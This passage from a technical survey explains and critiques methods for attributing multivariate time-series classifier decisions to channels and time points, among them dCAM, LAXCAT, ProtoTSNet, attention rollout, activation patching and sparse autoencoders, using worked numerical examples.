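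Bias is the average level, scale is the largest swing, and variance is how the size of the rapid fluctuations changes over time. To remove a concept, C-SHAP replaces it with the same concept from training recordings and puts the signal back together. With six concepts as players, there are only 64 coalitions, so Jutte and colleagues could calculate the Shapley values exactly.

In one test, a network used a single axis of an accelerometer above the knee to tell whether a person was standing, walking, sitting or lying. Bias (the signal's average level) and scale (the size of its swings) mattered most, which makes sense because the average level reflects the angle of the leg and walking produces the largest swings. A map of time points could not have shown this clearly. However, the result depends on the order in which the method extracts the concepts and on settings that Jutte and colleagues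 chose by eye. They have not yet tested whether users understand the explanations.

C-SHAP handles only one channel so far. Extending it to 12 ECG leads would give 72 players and $4.7 \times 10^{21}$ coalitions. Using one player per concept across all leads would keep the number of coalitions at 64, but the explanation would not show which lead mattered.

*MIX* (Tran, Doan and colleagues, 2025) also assigns credit to units other than time points, but uses a variant of integrated gradients rather than Shapley values. It applies the Haar wavelet transform, which repeatedly replaces neighbouring values with their average and their difference, to produce several views of the signal, from fine detail to broad shape. MIX explains each view separately, uses the best explanation to refine the others, then selects the most important features from all views and maps them back to the time axis. In tests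 on 11 datasets with three networks each, it was more faithful than earlier methods in 24 of the 33 combinations and more robust in 27. The tests used single-channel series, and Tran and colleagues leave multivariate series to future work.

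## Designing the input and the network so that channels stay separable

The methods described so far explain an already trained classifier. Another approach is to design the network to keep the channels separate and then read the explanation from its internal values. But some classes depend on several channels together, and a network that never combines channels cannot recognise them.

### Class activation maps

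A class activation map (CAM) needs a convolutional network that ends in a particular way. For each filter $k$, the last convolutional layer produces an activation $A_{k,t}$ at every time point $t$. The next layer, called global average pooling, averages each filter's activations over time. A linear layer then multiplies the averages by the class's weights $w_k$ and adds them up. Leaving out a constant, the score of the class is

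$$f(X)=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_t A_{k,t}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_t\sum_k w_k A_{k,t}$$

The second form only swaps the two sums. Its inner sum is the class activation map:

$$\text{CAM}(t)=\sum_k w_k A_{k,t}$$

The score is therefore the average height of this curve. Suppose two filters have activations of 0, 3, 0 and 1, 1, 1 over three time steps, with weights of 2 and −1. The curve's values are then −1, 5 and −1, which average to 1. The middle step raised the score and the other two lowered it.

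The curve does not show which channel mattered, because the first-layer filters of an ordinary network sum over all channels and pass on only the result. For the example ECG, the curve therefore has 450 values instead of 5,400. Copying it to every lead would produce all 5,400 values but add no information.

The timing is also approximate. The experiments in *dCAM* (Boniol, Meftah and colleagues, 2022) used a ResNet in which each position in the last layer depends on 40 consecutive time points.

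### Filtering each channel separately

The simplest remedy is to use filters that cover only one channel. Each filter slides along every channel in turn, so the activations keep their channel index and the map becomes a full table. The score is then

$$f(X)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_i g(x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the whole signal of channel $i$ and $g(x_i)$ is the average of its row in the map. Changing one channel alters only that channel's row, and the interaction $I$ between any two channels is exactly zero. The map is therefore faithful about channels. It even gives their Shapley values without any sampling, since a channel's Shapley value is the change in $g(x_i)/d$ when replacement values take the channel's place.

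But this network cannot detect that two events happened at the same moment in different channels. It also applies the same function $g$ to every channel, so swapping two channels leaves the score unchanged. It therefore could not make a diagnosis that depends on which ECG lead contains a certain shape.

Boniol and colleagues compared the designs on 23 real datasets. Separate filtering lowered the mean accuracy of a plain convolutional network from 0.758 to 0.701, and that of ResNet from 0.766 to 0.747. The loss was much larger on some datasets, such as Handwriting, which has three channels and 26 classes, where the plain network's accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

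An earlier design, MTEX-CNN, filters each channel separately in its first block, then uses filters that span all channels in its second. The explanation takes the important channels from the first block and the important times from the second, using Grad-CAM, a variant of CAM that gets its weights from gradients and so does not need the pooling layer. The second block can in principle learn patterns that involve several channels, but MTEX-CNN's mean accuracy on the 23 datasets was 0.717, closer to that of separate filtering than to that of the ordinary network.

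### dCAM: comparing different orders of the channels

Boniol and colleagues designed dCAM to combine channels and still produce a map for each one. The network receives a cube in which every row contains all the channels, shifted by one place from the row before. Three channels $a$, $b$ and $c$ give these rows:

| Row | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Map value at one time point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
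| 1 | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | 9 |
| 2 | $b$ | $c$ | $a$ | 0 |
| 3 | $c$ | $a$ | $b$ | 0 |

Each filter covers a whole row, so it can compare channels. It processes the rows one at a time, so the class activation map has one curve per row. A high value for row 1 means the network responded to the order $a$, $b$, $c$, but it doesn't yet show which channel mattered. In this example, $b$ contains the pattern, and the filters respond only when the pattern is in position 2.

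dCAM then sorts the values by channel and position. For each channel and each position, it looks up the row in which the channel occupies that position. Channel $a$ gets 9, 0, 0, channel $b$ gets 0, 9, 0 and channel $c$ gets 0, 0, 9. All three have the same set of values, so a single cube cannot identify the channel.

The method therefore shuffles the channels, builds a new cube and runs the same trained network again. Starting from $a$, $c$, $b$, the rows are $acb$, $cba$ and $bac$. Only $cba$ has $b$ in position 2, so it gets 9 and the others get 0. Averaging the two cubes gives:

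| Channel | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Variance | Variance × mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| $b$ | 0 | 9 | 0 | 18 | 54 |
| $c$ | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

The other four orders of three channels are shifted versions of these two and give the same rows, so including them would not change the averages. With more channels there are too many orders to try, so dCAM uses a random selection.

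The last column is the final attribution:

$$\text{dCAM}_{i,t}=\sigma^2_{i,t}\,\mu_t$$

Here $\sigma^2_{i,t}$ is the variance of channel $i$'s averages across the positions, and $\mu_t$ is the mean over all channels and positions, which is 3 in the example. (Boniol and colleagues calculate this mean with a different divisor, which changes only the scale.) The variance is meant to identify the channels that matter, since a channel's content probably matters if moving the channel changes the response. The mean reduces the attribution at times when the network hardly responds.

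In the example, $b$ receives 67% of the attribution. Channels $a$ and $c$ receive some of it because $b$ cannot be in position 2 when one of them is there. This effect shrinks as channels are added. With 12 channels and the same kind of filter, the relevant channel would receive 92%.

The variance rule can also fail completely. If the filters respond to $b$'s pattern equally in every position, all rows get the same value, every variance is zero, and the map is empty even though the label depends on $b$. Training does not rule out such filters, but Boniol and colleagues observed high variance for the planted channels in their experiments. Because a variance is never negative, all channels have the same sign at any given moment, so dCAM cannot show that one channel supported the class while another counted against it. Its attributions also do not average to the score, unlike the values of an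 ordinary class activation map.

The cube contains $d^2L$ values, or 64,800 for the example ECG instead of 5,400. The computation needed to run the network grows with the square of the number of channels, and every random order requires another run. Boniol and colleagues used 100 orders per recording and found that more channels required more orders. Training took longer per pass through the data but needed fewer passes, so the total time was similar.

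The cube did not reduce accuracy much, if at all. Mean accuracy on the 23 datasets rose from 0.766 to 0.793 for ResNet and fell from 0.735 to 0.723 for InceptionTime. More than half of ResNet's gain came from StandWalkJump, a dataset of only 27 recordings, where accuracy rose from 0.66 to 1.00. All these accuracies may be somewhat too high because the rule for stopping training used the test data.

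If the network misclassifies many of the shuffled orders, the map is probably poor. But some maps were poor even when the network classified nearly all the orders correctly.

### One task for single channels and one for coincidences

Boniol and colleagues tested the designs on recordings with 10 to 100 channels, which they assembled from collections of single signals. One collection, StarLightCurves, contains measurements of stars' changing brightness. They built the background from one class of curves and planted pieces of another class as patterns.

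In the first task, one class has patterns in two random channels and the other has none, so finding a pattern in any one channel is enough to identify the class. In the second task, both classes contain patterns, and the label depends on whether two of them occur at the same time in different channels. The table shows classification accuracy, then the map's area under the precision-recall curve, for the StarLightCurves data. "dResNet" is ResNet with the cube as its input.

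| Network | Single channel, 10 channels | Coincidence, 10 channels | Single channel, 100 channels | Coincidence, 100 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet with CAM | 0.95 / 0.07 | 0.71 / 0.026 | 0.64 / 0.003 | 0.59 / 0.002 |
| ResNet with separate filters | 1.00 / 0.92 | 0.53 / 0.025 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 0.50 / 0.002 |
| MTEX-CNN | 0.99 / 0.40 | 0.58 / 0.15 | 0.55 / 0.01 | 0.52 / 0.01 |
| dResNet with dCAM | 1.00 / 0.38 | 1.00 / 0.43 | 0.97 / 0.26 | 0.56 / 0.004 |
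| Random map | – / 0.02 | – / 0.02 | – / 0.002 | – / 0.002 |

Separate filtering gave by far the best maps when single channels were enough to identify the class, even with 100 channels. On the coincidence task, both its map and its classification were no better than chance, with an accuracy of 0.53 for two equally common classes. No explanation method could have found the relevant patterns in that network, because it had not learned to use them.

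With 10 channels, dResNet solved both tasks. Its maps scored about 20 times as high as random ones but were still far from complete. The network may be able to classify the series without using every planted cell, as in the benchmark of Ismail and colleagues, but that probably explains little of the gap, since separate filtering scored 0.92 on the same kind of pattern.

The coincidence task became harder as the number of channels grew. dResNet's accuracy was still 1.00 with 20 channels but only 0.58 with 40. A plain convolutional network with the cube as input still reached 0.88 with 40 channels but fell to 0.64 with 60. With 100 channels, no network's accuracy exceeded 0.60 and the maps were close to useless. Results on a second collection, ShapesAll, were similar, although some maps remained well above chance with 60 channels.

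A network with separate filters is therefore worth training first. If it is as accurate as one that combines channels, its map is the better choice. If it is clearly less accurate, it is probably missing patterns across channels or information about which channel is which, and its map cannot show either.

### Surgeons and 76 sensors

Boniol and colleagues also applied dCAM to JIGSAWS, which contains recordings of surgeons stitching with a robot. The surgeon holds two of the robot's four manipulators, and the other two move the instruments. Each manipulator supplies 19 channels for its position, rotation, speed and gripper angle, which makes 76 in total. Novices with less than ten hours of experience made 19 of the 39 recordings.

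The network separated novices, intermediates and experts without error in ten random splits of the data, although each test set held only about eight recordings. For novices, the gripper angles of the surgeon's controls and the rotation of the controls and instruments had the highest attributions, while speeds hardly mattered. The left gripper angle stood out when novices pulled the thread with the left hand, and the right gripper angle and two entries of a rotation matrix stood out when they used the right hand to help tighten the stitch.

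An earlier study with ordinary class activation maps had also found that the left-hand gesture was typical of novices, but it could not identify which sensors were involved. This agreement supports the time intervals that dCAM highlighted. Its choice of sensors is harder to verify because a rotation matrix has nine entries but only three degrees of freedom, so other entries contain much of the same information as the two that dCAM highlighted.

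The perfect accuracy should also be treated with caution, because if recordings of the same surgeon were in both the training and test sets, the network may have recognised personal habits instead of skill. An instructor should therefore check a finding like this against the video before telling a trainee to change their grip.

### Joining the channels end to end

Another option is to remove the channel axis. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) joined the channels end to end, so that eight channels of 161 points became one series of 1,288 points. They trained single-signal classifiers on this series, explained them, and cut the explanation back into eight rows, so that each value belongs to a known channel. This approach works with any explanation method for single signals.

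However, values from the same moment end up at least 161 places apart, so a short filter cannot compare them. Each join also creates an artificial jump in the signal. The next table compares this approach with classifiers that take the channels together and, for ROCKET, with a combination of one classifier per channel.

| Dataset | ROCKET, together | ROCKET, joined | ROCKET, one per channel | dResNet, together | dResNet, joined |
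|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military press, 8 channels | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Jump, 3 channels | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Synthetic, Gaussian noise, 20 channels | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Synthetic, autoregressive noise, 20 channels | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Serramazza and colleagues conclude that joining channels works as well as using multivariate classifiers directly. Their results support this for the jump data, where one channel contains most of the evidence. But with joining, dResNet scored 11 percentage points lower on the military press, a lifting exercise in which no single channel is enough, and ROCKET scored 21 and 14 points lower on the two synthetic datasets.

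The resulting map explains the joined classifier. If the classifier in use takes the channels together, it may rely on different channels, even if it is just as accurate. Explanation can also be slow. Computing Shapley values for the joined military press data took 24 hours with ten segments per channel. dCAM took 15 minutes but scored much lower in a perturbation test.

### Separate attention for channels and time

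LAXCAT, a network that Hsieh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Multivariate Time Series Classification*, introduced, gives each channel its own filters. These turn every time interval $t$ of channel $i$ into a list of features $c_{i,t}$. The network then combines the features in two steps:

$$z=\sum_t\beta_t\sum_i\alpha_{i,t}\,c_{i,t}$$

The channel weights $\alpha_{i,t}$ add up to 1 within each interval, and the time weights $\beta_t$ add up to 1 over all intervals. Small networks calculate both sets of weights from the recording. The channel weights depend on the features of all channels in the interval, so LAXCAT can respond to combinations of channels. A final network predicts the label from $z$. The explanation is the product $\alpha_{i,t}\beta_t$, which gives each channel a share of the attention in each interval.

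LAXCAT was more accurate than the methods Hsieh and colleagues compared it with. It distinguished left from right fist movements in 15-channel brain recordings (EEG) with 87.2% accuracy, compared with 84.1% for the best recurrent network. On seizure detection, the figures were 76.6% and 72.2%. But Hsieh and colleagues did not test ROCKET or an ordinary convolutional network, so it is unclear how much the design reduces accuracy. Without the two attention steps, accuracy on one air-pollution task fell from 50.7% to 40.3%, so attention affects the predictions.

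Even so, the weights may not be a faithful explanation. Suppose channel $a$ has a weight of 0.9 and a feature value of 0, while channel $b$ has a weight of 0.1 and a feature value of 20. The weighted sum is 2, all of it from $b$, but the explanation attributes 90% of it to $a$. The weights also don't show how the final network uses the features. Attention inside transformers has the same problem.

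Hsieh and colleagues expected attention to fall on the seven EEG channels nearest the motor cortex after the movement began, and they measured the share that did. It was 24.17% for LAXCAT and 19.91% and 22.08% for two recurrent networks. They take this as evidence for LAXCAT. However, those seven channels are nearly half of the 15 recorded, and the period after the movement began is half of the recording, so evenly spread attention would put 23.3% there.

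The example maps from two people look more convincing, with most attention on the side of the brain opposite the moving hand, as expected. In a synthetic test, where a square wave in one of three channels determined the class, only 10.93% of the attention fell on the wave. Attention spread evenly across all channels and times would put about the same share on the wave if it lasted a third of the recording. A network can therefore be accurate while its attention weights reveal little about which parts of the input it used.

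### Similarity to examples

*ProtoTSNet* (Małkus, Bobek and Nalepa, 2025) explains a label by comparing the recording with examples. The network learns prototypes, each tied to a real stretch of a training recording. For a new recording, it finds the stretch most similar to each prototype and scores each class by a weighted sum of these similarities. A user might see that part of a hand's path resembles part of a known recording of the same sign.

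A prototype spans all channels, so the match does not show which of them made the two stretches similar. ProtoTSNet provides information about channels separately. Its input goes through 32 small encoders, each of which receives a random subset of the channels and produces one feature. A mixing layer then combines these features using weights $w_{e,j}$, which connect encoder $e$ to the new feature $j$. The importance of channel $i$ is

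$$M_i=\sum_j\Big|\sum_e\delta_{e,i}\,w_{e,j}\Big|$$

where $\delta_{e,i}$ is 1 if encoder $e$ receives channel $i$ and 0 if it does not.

This gives one number per channel for the whole model, not for a particular recording or prototype. It can also assign importance to channels that the network doesn't use. If an encoder receives $a$ and $b$ but uses only $a$, its weights count fully towards the scores of both. Małkus and colleagues acknowledge that importance can be overestimated when each encoder receives many channels. In a simple synthetic test with three channels, the irrelevant channel did score lower than the other two.

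ProtoTSNet had a mean accuracy of 66.8% on the 26 datasets where both methods finished, compared with 72.4% for ROCKET. It did better than ROCKET on the 1,345-channel recordings of ducks and geese (68.8% against 52.0%) and much worse on Handwriting (20.2% against 59.5%). The separate encoders probably did not cause the lower average accuracy, since replacing them with an ordinary encoder did not significantly change the results.

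The class score is a weighted sum of similarities, so a list of all the terms describes the last step of the calculation exactly. With the usual ten prototypes per class, the list for a dataset of 15 hand signs has 150 terms. Showing only the best match is simpler but can mislead. In a version with two prototypes per class, the best match belonged to the correct class for about 90% of recordings in a typical class, but for only 8% in one class. Because the network measures similarity between internal features, two stretches of signal can also match without looking alike.

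Małkus and colleagues tried to simplify the sum by penalising negative weights, so that the network would rely more on what a recording resembles and less on what it doesn't. With the strongest penalty, accuracy on the hand signs fell from 88.3% to 85.2%.

### Adding up the contributions of segments

TimeSliver, which Pandey and colleagues designed, makes the class score a sum over short, overlapping segments of the recording. It describes each segment $s$ in two ways. The numbers $Z_{s,u}$ record how often each channel's values fall within a certain range, with a separate index $u$ for every combination of channel and range. The numbers $Q_{s,v}$ are features from learned filters. Leaving out a constant, the score is

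$$f(X)=\sum_s\Big[\sum_{u,v}w_{u,v}\,Z_{s,u}\,Q_{s,v}\Big]$$

The bracket is the exact contribution of segment $s$, but TimeSliver's map does not use it directly. For each combination of $u$ and $v$, the map divides each segment's contribution by the largest contribution from any segment. Suppose two segments contribute 10 and 5 through one combination, and 0.1 and 0.2 through another, with both weights equal to 1. Their contributions total 10.1 and 5.2, but after the division both totals are 1.5.

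Pandey and colleagues show that the attributions add up to the classifier's score only under restrictive conditions, including omitting this division and having no contributions of the opposite sign. Omitting the division lowered the map's score by at most 0.03 in four synthetic tests, so a more faithful version would score almost as well.

The design does not seem to reduce accuracy much overall. TimeSliver averaged 75.6% on 26 datasets, compared with 74.3% for InceptionTime and 70.2% for ROCKET. But on single-channel sleep EEG recordings, it reached 72%, compared with 78% for an ordinary convolutional network.

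On the task with trends planted in four channels, TimeSliver's map scored 0.94 and TimeX++'s scored 0.76. These scores measure only timing, so they are not comparable with the earlier TimeX results, which also depended on finding the right channel.

Pandey and colleagues leave channel attribution for future work. Adding up the terms in the bracket by channel would not be enough, even though each $u$ belongs to one channel, because the filters that produce $Q_{s,v}$ combine all the channels, as in an ordinary convolutional network. If a pattern in lead V1 produced a large $Q_{s,v}$, the total for lead II could still be high just because lead II's values fell in a range with a large weight.

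## Tracing channel information through the layers

A network may keep its input channels separate through its first layers even if it was not designed to. A researcher can then trace each channel up to the layer where it mixes with the others. After that, an activation may still correspond to a moment in time, but inspecting it no longer shows which channel it came from.

### Where the channels first mix

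Most recent work on the internals of time-series networks is about transformers. A transformer represents each piece of its input as a list of numbers called a token. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head has its own weights for how much every token takes from every other token. What we can learn about channels from these weights depends on which piece of the input each token represents.

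*HealthCAT* (2026), a transformer for data from wearable sensors, mixes the channels in its first layer by combining all the sensor values at one time step into a single token. Each attention weight therefore connects two time steps, so the explanation can score time steps but not individual channels. A convolution that spans all channels has the same effect.

Other networks mix the channels later, through attention. *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (Qiu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes iTransformer, a forecasting model that turns each channel's whole series into one token. An attention weight then connects two channels but doesn't show which time steps are involved. *Chronos-2* (2026), another forecasting model, alternates between attention over time within one series and attention across series at the same moment. Separate layers handle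 the exchange between channels, so a score for a head in those layers concerns only that exchange.

Some models for medical signals use smaller tokens. *CADENCE* (Duan, Al-Kindi and colleagues, 2026) studies an ECG model called CSFM, which cuts each lead into 100-millisecond pieces and turns each piece into a token, giving 1,200 tokens for a ten-second recording. An attention head's weight therefore connects one lead at one moment with any lead at the same moment or another. *PhysioWave-T* (2026) also uses a separate token for each stretch of time in each channel, and adds a learned code for the sensor's name to every token.

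PatchTST, a forecasting model that Qiu and colleagues also cover, passes each channel separately through the same transformer. Its attention heads connect stretches of a single channel, so every head score belongs to one channel. PatchTST can forecast each channel without mixing them. A classifier with the same design would mix the channels only at the output, and it could miss coincidences between them, like the networks in the previous section that filter each channel separately.

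Even when each channel starts with its own token, attention across channels mixes their information. In an ECG model, for example, the token for lead V1 also contains information from other leads after one layer of this attention. A second-layer attention weight on that token applies to the mixture, so tracing it back to the input channels requires combining the attention weights from both layers.

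### Multiplying attention through the layers

The usual first step is to average the attention weights over the heads of a layer, but this can hide how much each head affects the output. If one of two heads attends only to channel $a$ and the other only to channel $b$, the average gives each channel half the weight, even if later layers don't use the second head's output. *GMAR* (2025), a method for image models, uses gradients to weight the heads instead.

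*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced attention rollout, which multiplies the averaged weights through the layers. It also allows for the residual connection: a layer adds its result to the old token instead of overwriting it, so each token keeps part of its own content. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), a study of image models, gives equal weight to the two parts:

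$$\hat A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 \bar A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}$$

Here $\bar A^{(\ell)}$ contains the averaged attention weights of layer $\ell$, with one row for each receiving token and one column for each source token. The identity matrix $I$ represents the part of its own information that each token keeps.

The following example has two layers and two channels, $a$ and $b$, with one token each. The classifier computes its score from $a$'s token after the second layer, so $b$'s row in that layer is not needed.

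| Receiving token | Attention to $a$ | Attention to $b$ | $a$, with residual | $b$, with residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, $a$ | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Layer 1, $b$ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Layer 2, $a$ | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

In the second layer, $a$'s token takes 0.7 from itself and 0.3 from $b$'s token, and both already contain a mixture of the two channels. The rollout scores are therefore

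$$R_a = 0.7\times0.6+0.3\times0.3 = 0.51, \qquad R_b = 0.7\times0.4+0.3\times0.7 = 0.49$$

The second layer's attention alone gives $b$ a score of 0.6, and averaging $a$'s attention over the two layers gives $b$ a score of 0.7. So the same weights can rank either channel first, depending on the scoring method. In a network like CSFM, a lead's rollout score would be the sum of its 100 tokens' scores.

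*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* also proposes attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each input to the output. In the example, this gives 0.9 for $a$ and 0.7 for $b$. The amount of computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout, so attention flow is hardly practical for 1,200 tokens.

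No method of combining attention weights has become standard for time series. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2023) write in *Extracting Interpretable Local and Global Representations from Attention on Time Series* that it is unclear how to read or combine the attention matrices of a transformer classifier. They designed their own method for a single channel, and they note that multiple channels are harder still because one series can influence another.

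### Why attention weights do not show cause

Like LAXCAT's attention weights, rollout leaves out the values that the weights multiply. If each token in the example holds a single number and the layers only take these weighted averages, the score is $0.51a + 0.49b$. With $a=10$ and $b=0$, the score is 5.1 and all of it comes from $a$, but rollout still assigns $b$ 49% of the attribution.

Real layers also transform a token's content before passing it on, and they may discard most of it, so a channel can receive a large weight without affecting the score. Conversely, a channel with almost no weight of its own may determine which of two other channels the head attends to, because the network computes the attention weights from the channels themselves. Rollout misses this influence because it treats the weights as fixed. Its scores are also unsigned and identical for every class, so they don't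 show whether a channel counted for or against a particular class.

*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies rollout to regression models and presents it as a description of how information is exchanged through attention, not of how the hidden states develop. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews work on language models and concludes that changing what a head does provides stronger evidence than looking at its weights.

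### Passing relevance back

Layer-wise relevance propagation takes the values into account as well as the weights. It starts with the score at the output and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it:

$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

where $z_{jk}$ is the amount that unit $j$ contributed to the value of unit $k$. The fractions for each $k$ add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

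With $a=10$ and $b=0$, the first layer of the example gives $a$'s token a value of 6 and $b$'s token a value of 3. The second layer computes 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.2 + 0.9 = 5.1. Tracing this output back assigns 4.2 to $a$'s token and 0.9 to $b$'s token. Both tokens got their whole value from channel $a$, so all 5.1 is attributed to $a$ and none to $b$, which is correct in this case.

The method becomes unstable when contributions cancel. If contributions of 5 and −4.9 give a unit a value of 0.1, and the unit has a relevance of 1, the two shares are 50 and −49. Practical versions add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the shares less extreme but loses some of the total relevance. Versions for transformers often treat the attention weights as constants, so they also miss a channel that affects the output only by changing those weights. A conserved total doesn't prove that the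 division is correct, since giving all 5.1 points to $b$ would conserve it too.

### Copying activations between recordings

Activation patching tests for cause by changing the network's internal values. The researcher runs the network on a recording that it classifies correctly and stores the activations. The network then runs on a recording that it gets wrong, and the researcher replaces one part of its activations with the stored ones. The effect is the change in the probability of the true class:

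$$\Delta P = P_{\text{patched}}(y_{\text{true}})-P_{\text{original}}(y_{\text{true}})$$

Activation patching comes from research on language models. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes it as a variant of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. In November 2025, Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues brought it to time-series classification in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification*.

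They trained a transformer to tell which of nine speakers had pronounced a Japanese vowel. Each recording has 12 channels of features calculated from the sound, over 25 time steps. The network has three layers with eight heads each, and it misclassified nine of the 370 test recordings, an accuracy of 97.57%. For the main experiment, they chose two recordings of the same speaker. The network misclassified one, giving the true speaker a probability of only 0.107, and classified the other correctly with full confidence.

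Patching all the heads of the first layer raised the probability by about 0.89, to almost 1, and patching later layers had smaller effects. Patching only head 6 of the first layer (numbering from 0) raised it by 0.68, and patching head 0, 4, 5 or 7 of that layer alone also brought it above 0.78. Five of the eight heads were therefore each nearly enough by themselves, and their separate gains add up to more than 3.3, though the probability could rise by only 0.89. This looks more like redundancy than the sparse circuit Kalnāre and colleagues see, in which a few heads produce most of the effect.

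Both recordings come from the same speaker, and patching a whole layer copies much of the information about the correctly classified one. The result shows that these activations are enough to identify the speaker, but not that the original error arose in the first layer.

### When the separate effects do not add up

Kalnāre and colleagues then patched the output of head 6 one time step at a time. About half of the steps had almost no effect, four raised the probability by more than 0.05, and two lowered it slightly. The 25 changes add up to 0.43, whereas patching the whole head raised the probability by 0.68. The researchers attribute the difference to steps that reinforce one another.

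The probability scale could produce such a gap without any reinforcement. Suppose that every step raised the log-odds, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, by the same amount and that these increases added up. Going from 0.107 to 0.787 takes an increase of 3.43 in the log-odds, or 0.137 per step. One step alone raises the probability from 0.107 to 0.121, and 25 gains of that size add up to only 0.35, while the full increase is 0.68. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), a study of language models, warns that patching results depend on the measure of effect, the pair of inputs and the size of the patch.

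Patching several places at once gives better evidence of interaction. Kalnāre and colleagues ranked all combinations of layer, head and time step by their separate effects and then applied them together, starting with the strongest:

| Patch added | Gain alone | Gain when added | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First layer, head 7, step 21 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.234 |
| 2. Second layer, head 7, step 21 | 0.087 | 0.045 | 0.279 |
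| 3. Third layer, head 7, step 22 | 0.081 | 0.034 | 0.313 |
| 4. First layer, head 6, step 16 | 0.064 | 0.100 | 0.413 |
| 5. First layer, head 3, step 17 | 0.062 | 0.127 | 0.540 |
| 6. Next in the ranking | | −0.061 | 0.478 |

The second and third patches added less than they did alone, perhaps because the first had already changed what the later layers received. The sixth patch lowered the probability, although it was among the most helpful when tested alone. The probability scale can't explain this drop, because adding positive effects can't produce a negative one. With ten patches, the probability reached 0.745. The patches that help most individually therefore don't necessarily make the best set.

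The detailed results come from two pairs of recordings. Patching the first layer had the largest effect in both pairs, 0.67 in the second. A single head restored most of the probability only in the first pair; in the second, the best head added only 0.19.

### A causal graph without channels

Kalnāre and colleagues summarise the patches in a graph that leads from time steps through heads to the class. The graph cannot have nodes for channels because three convolutional layers combine all 12 channels before the first attention layer, so each position that enters a head already mixes them.

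"Step 21" in the graph is a position inside the network, and the evidence there may have come from a different moment in the recording. The three convolutions have filters 5, 3 and 3 steps wide, so a single position draws on nine steps of the recording. A head's output at step 21 also contains information from every other position the head attended to.

One could add channels to such a graph by starting the patch at the input. The first step is to copy one channel from the correctly classified recording into the misclassified one, run the network and store the output of one head. The second is to patch only that output into a run on the unchanged misclassified recording. The gain measures how much of the channel's effect passes through the head. For 12 channels and 24 heads, this takes 12 runs to store the outputs and 288 patched runs, which is little computation for a network of this size.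 The copied channel may not match the other 11, as with the swaps in CoMTE, so the test is worth repeating with several donor recordings.

In *Unveiling Signal Property Usage in Transformers for Time Series Classification*, Munasinghe and Wickramanayake train a decoder to rebuild the input signal from a classifier's internal representation, then mask one attention head at a time and measure which properties of the rebuilt signal degrade. In four transformer classifiers, the lower layers mainly carried local properties such as amplitude and sharp transitions, and the deeper layers carried trend and seasonality. The method scores signal properties, not individual channels. It also measures what the representation contains, which may be more than the classifier uses for its decision.

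### Sparse autoencoders

A single unit inside a network often responds to several unrelated things, because a network can store more features than it has units by letting them overlap. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second, small network that converts an activation vector $x$ into a code $z$, in which only a few entries are active, and then rebuilds the vector as $\hat x$. Kalnāre and colleagues trained theirs to minimise

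$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_j|z_j|$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most of the code near zero. They treat each entry of the code as a unit and interpret it by looking at the recordings that activate it most.

Unit 15 was most active near step 22 in recordings that all came from one speaker. Around that step, channels 2, 5 and 9 peaked together while channel 7 dipped. A saliency map would show this kind of pattern as four separate marks. The pattern appeared even though the convolutions had already mixed the channels.

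But Kalnāre and colleagues found the pattern by looking at the recordings, and they did not test it causally. Something else that this speaker's recordings have in common could be activating the unit. Flattening the peak in one channel at a time and measuring the unit's activation would show which of the four channels the activation depends on. To test whether the classifier uses the unit, one could amplify it, rebuild the activations from the changed code, patch them in and check whether the predicted probability of that speaker rises. Kalnāre and colleagues propose this second test but leave it for later work.

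Results from forecasting show why the second test matters. Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, trained sparse autoencoders on small PatchTST forecasting models. Amplifying the ten most active units fivefold changed the forecasts by only about 0.03 on average, on data scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so strong activity was a poor sign of influence in these models. Yıldırım also cites a finding that sparse autoencoders can extract seemingly meaningful units even from transformers with random weights, so an untrained copy of the classifier would be a useful control.

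### Tying the units to channels

Duan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 units on the last layer of CSFM. CSFM has a separate token for each lead and moment, so they could see where in the ECG each unit became active. For right bundle branch block, the units with the most weight responded to the end of the QRS complex in leads V1 and V2, where cardiologists look for this condition.

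This is more informative about channels than the speaker study, but it has two weaknesses. The sixth layer's token for V1 has been through six rounds of attention, so a unit active there may be responding to another lead. Duan and colleagues also removed some units, including those active across many leads, before having a language model describe the remaining 2,991. The described units therefore look more lead-specific than the dictionary as a whole.

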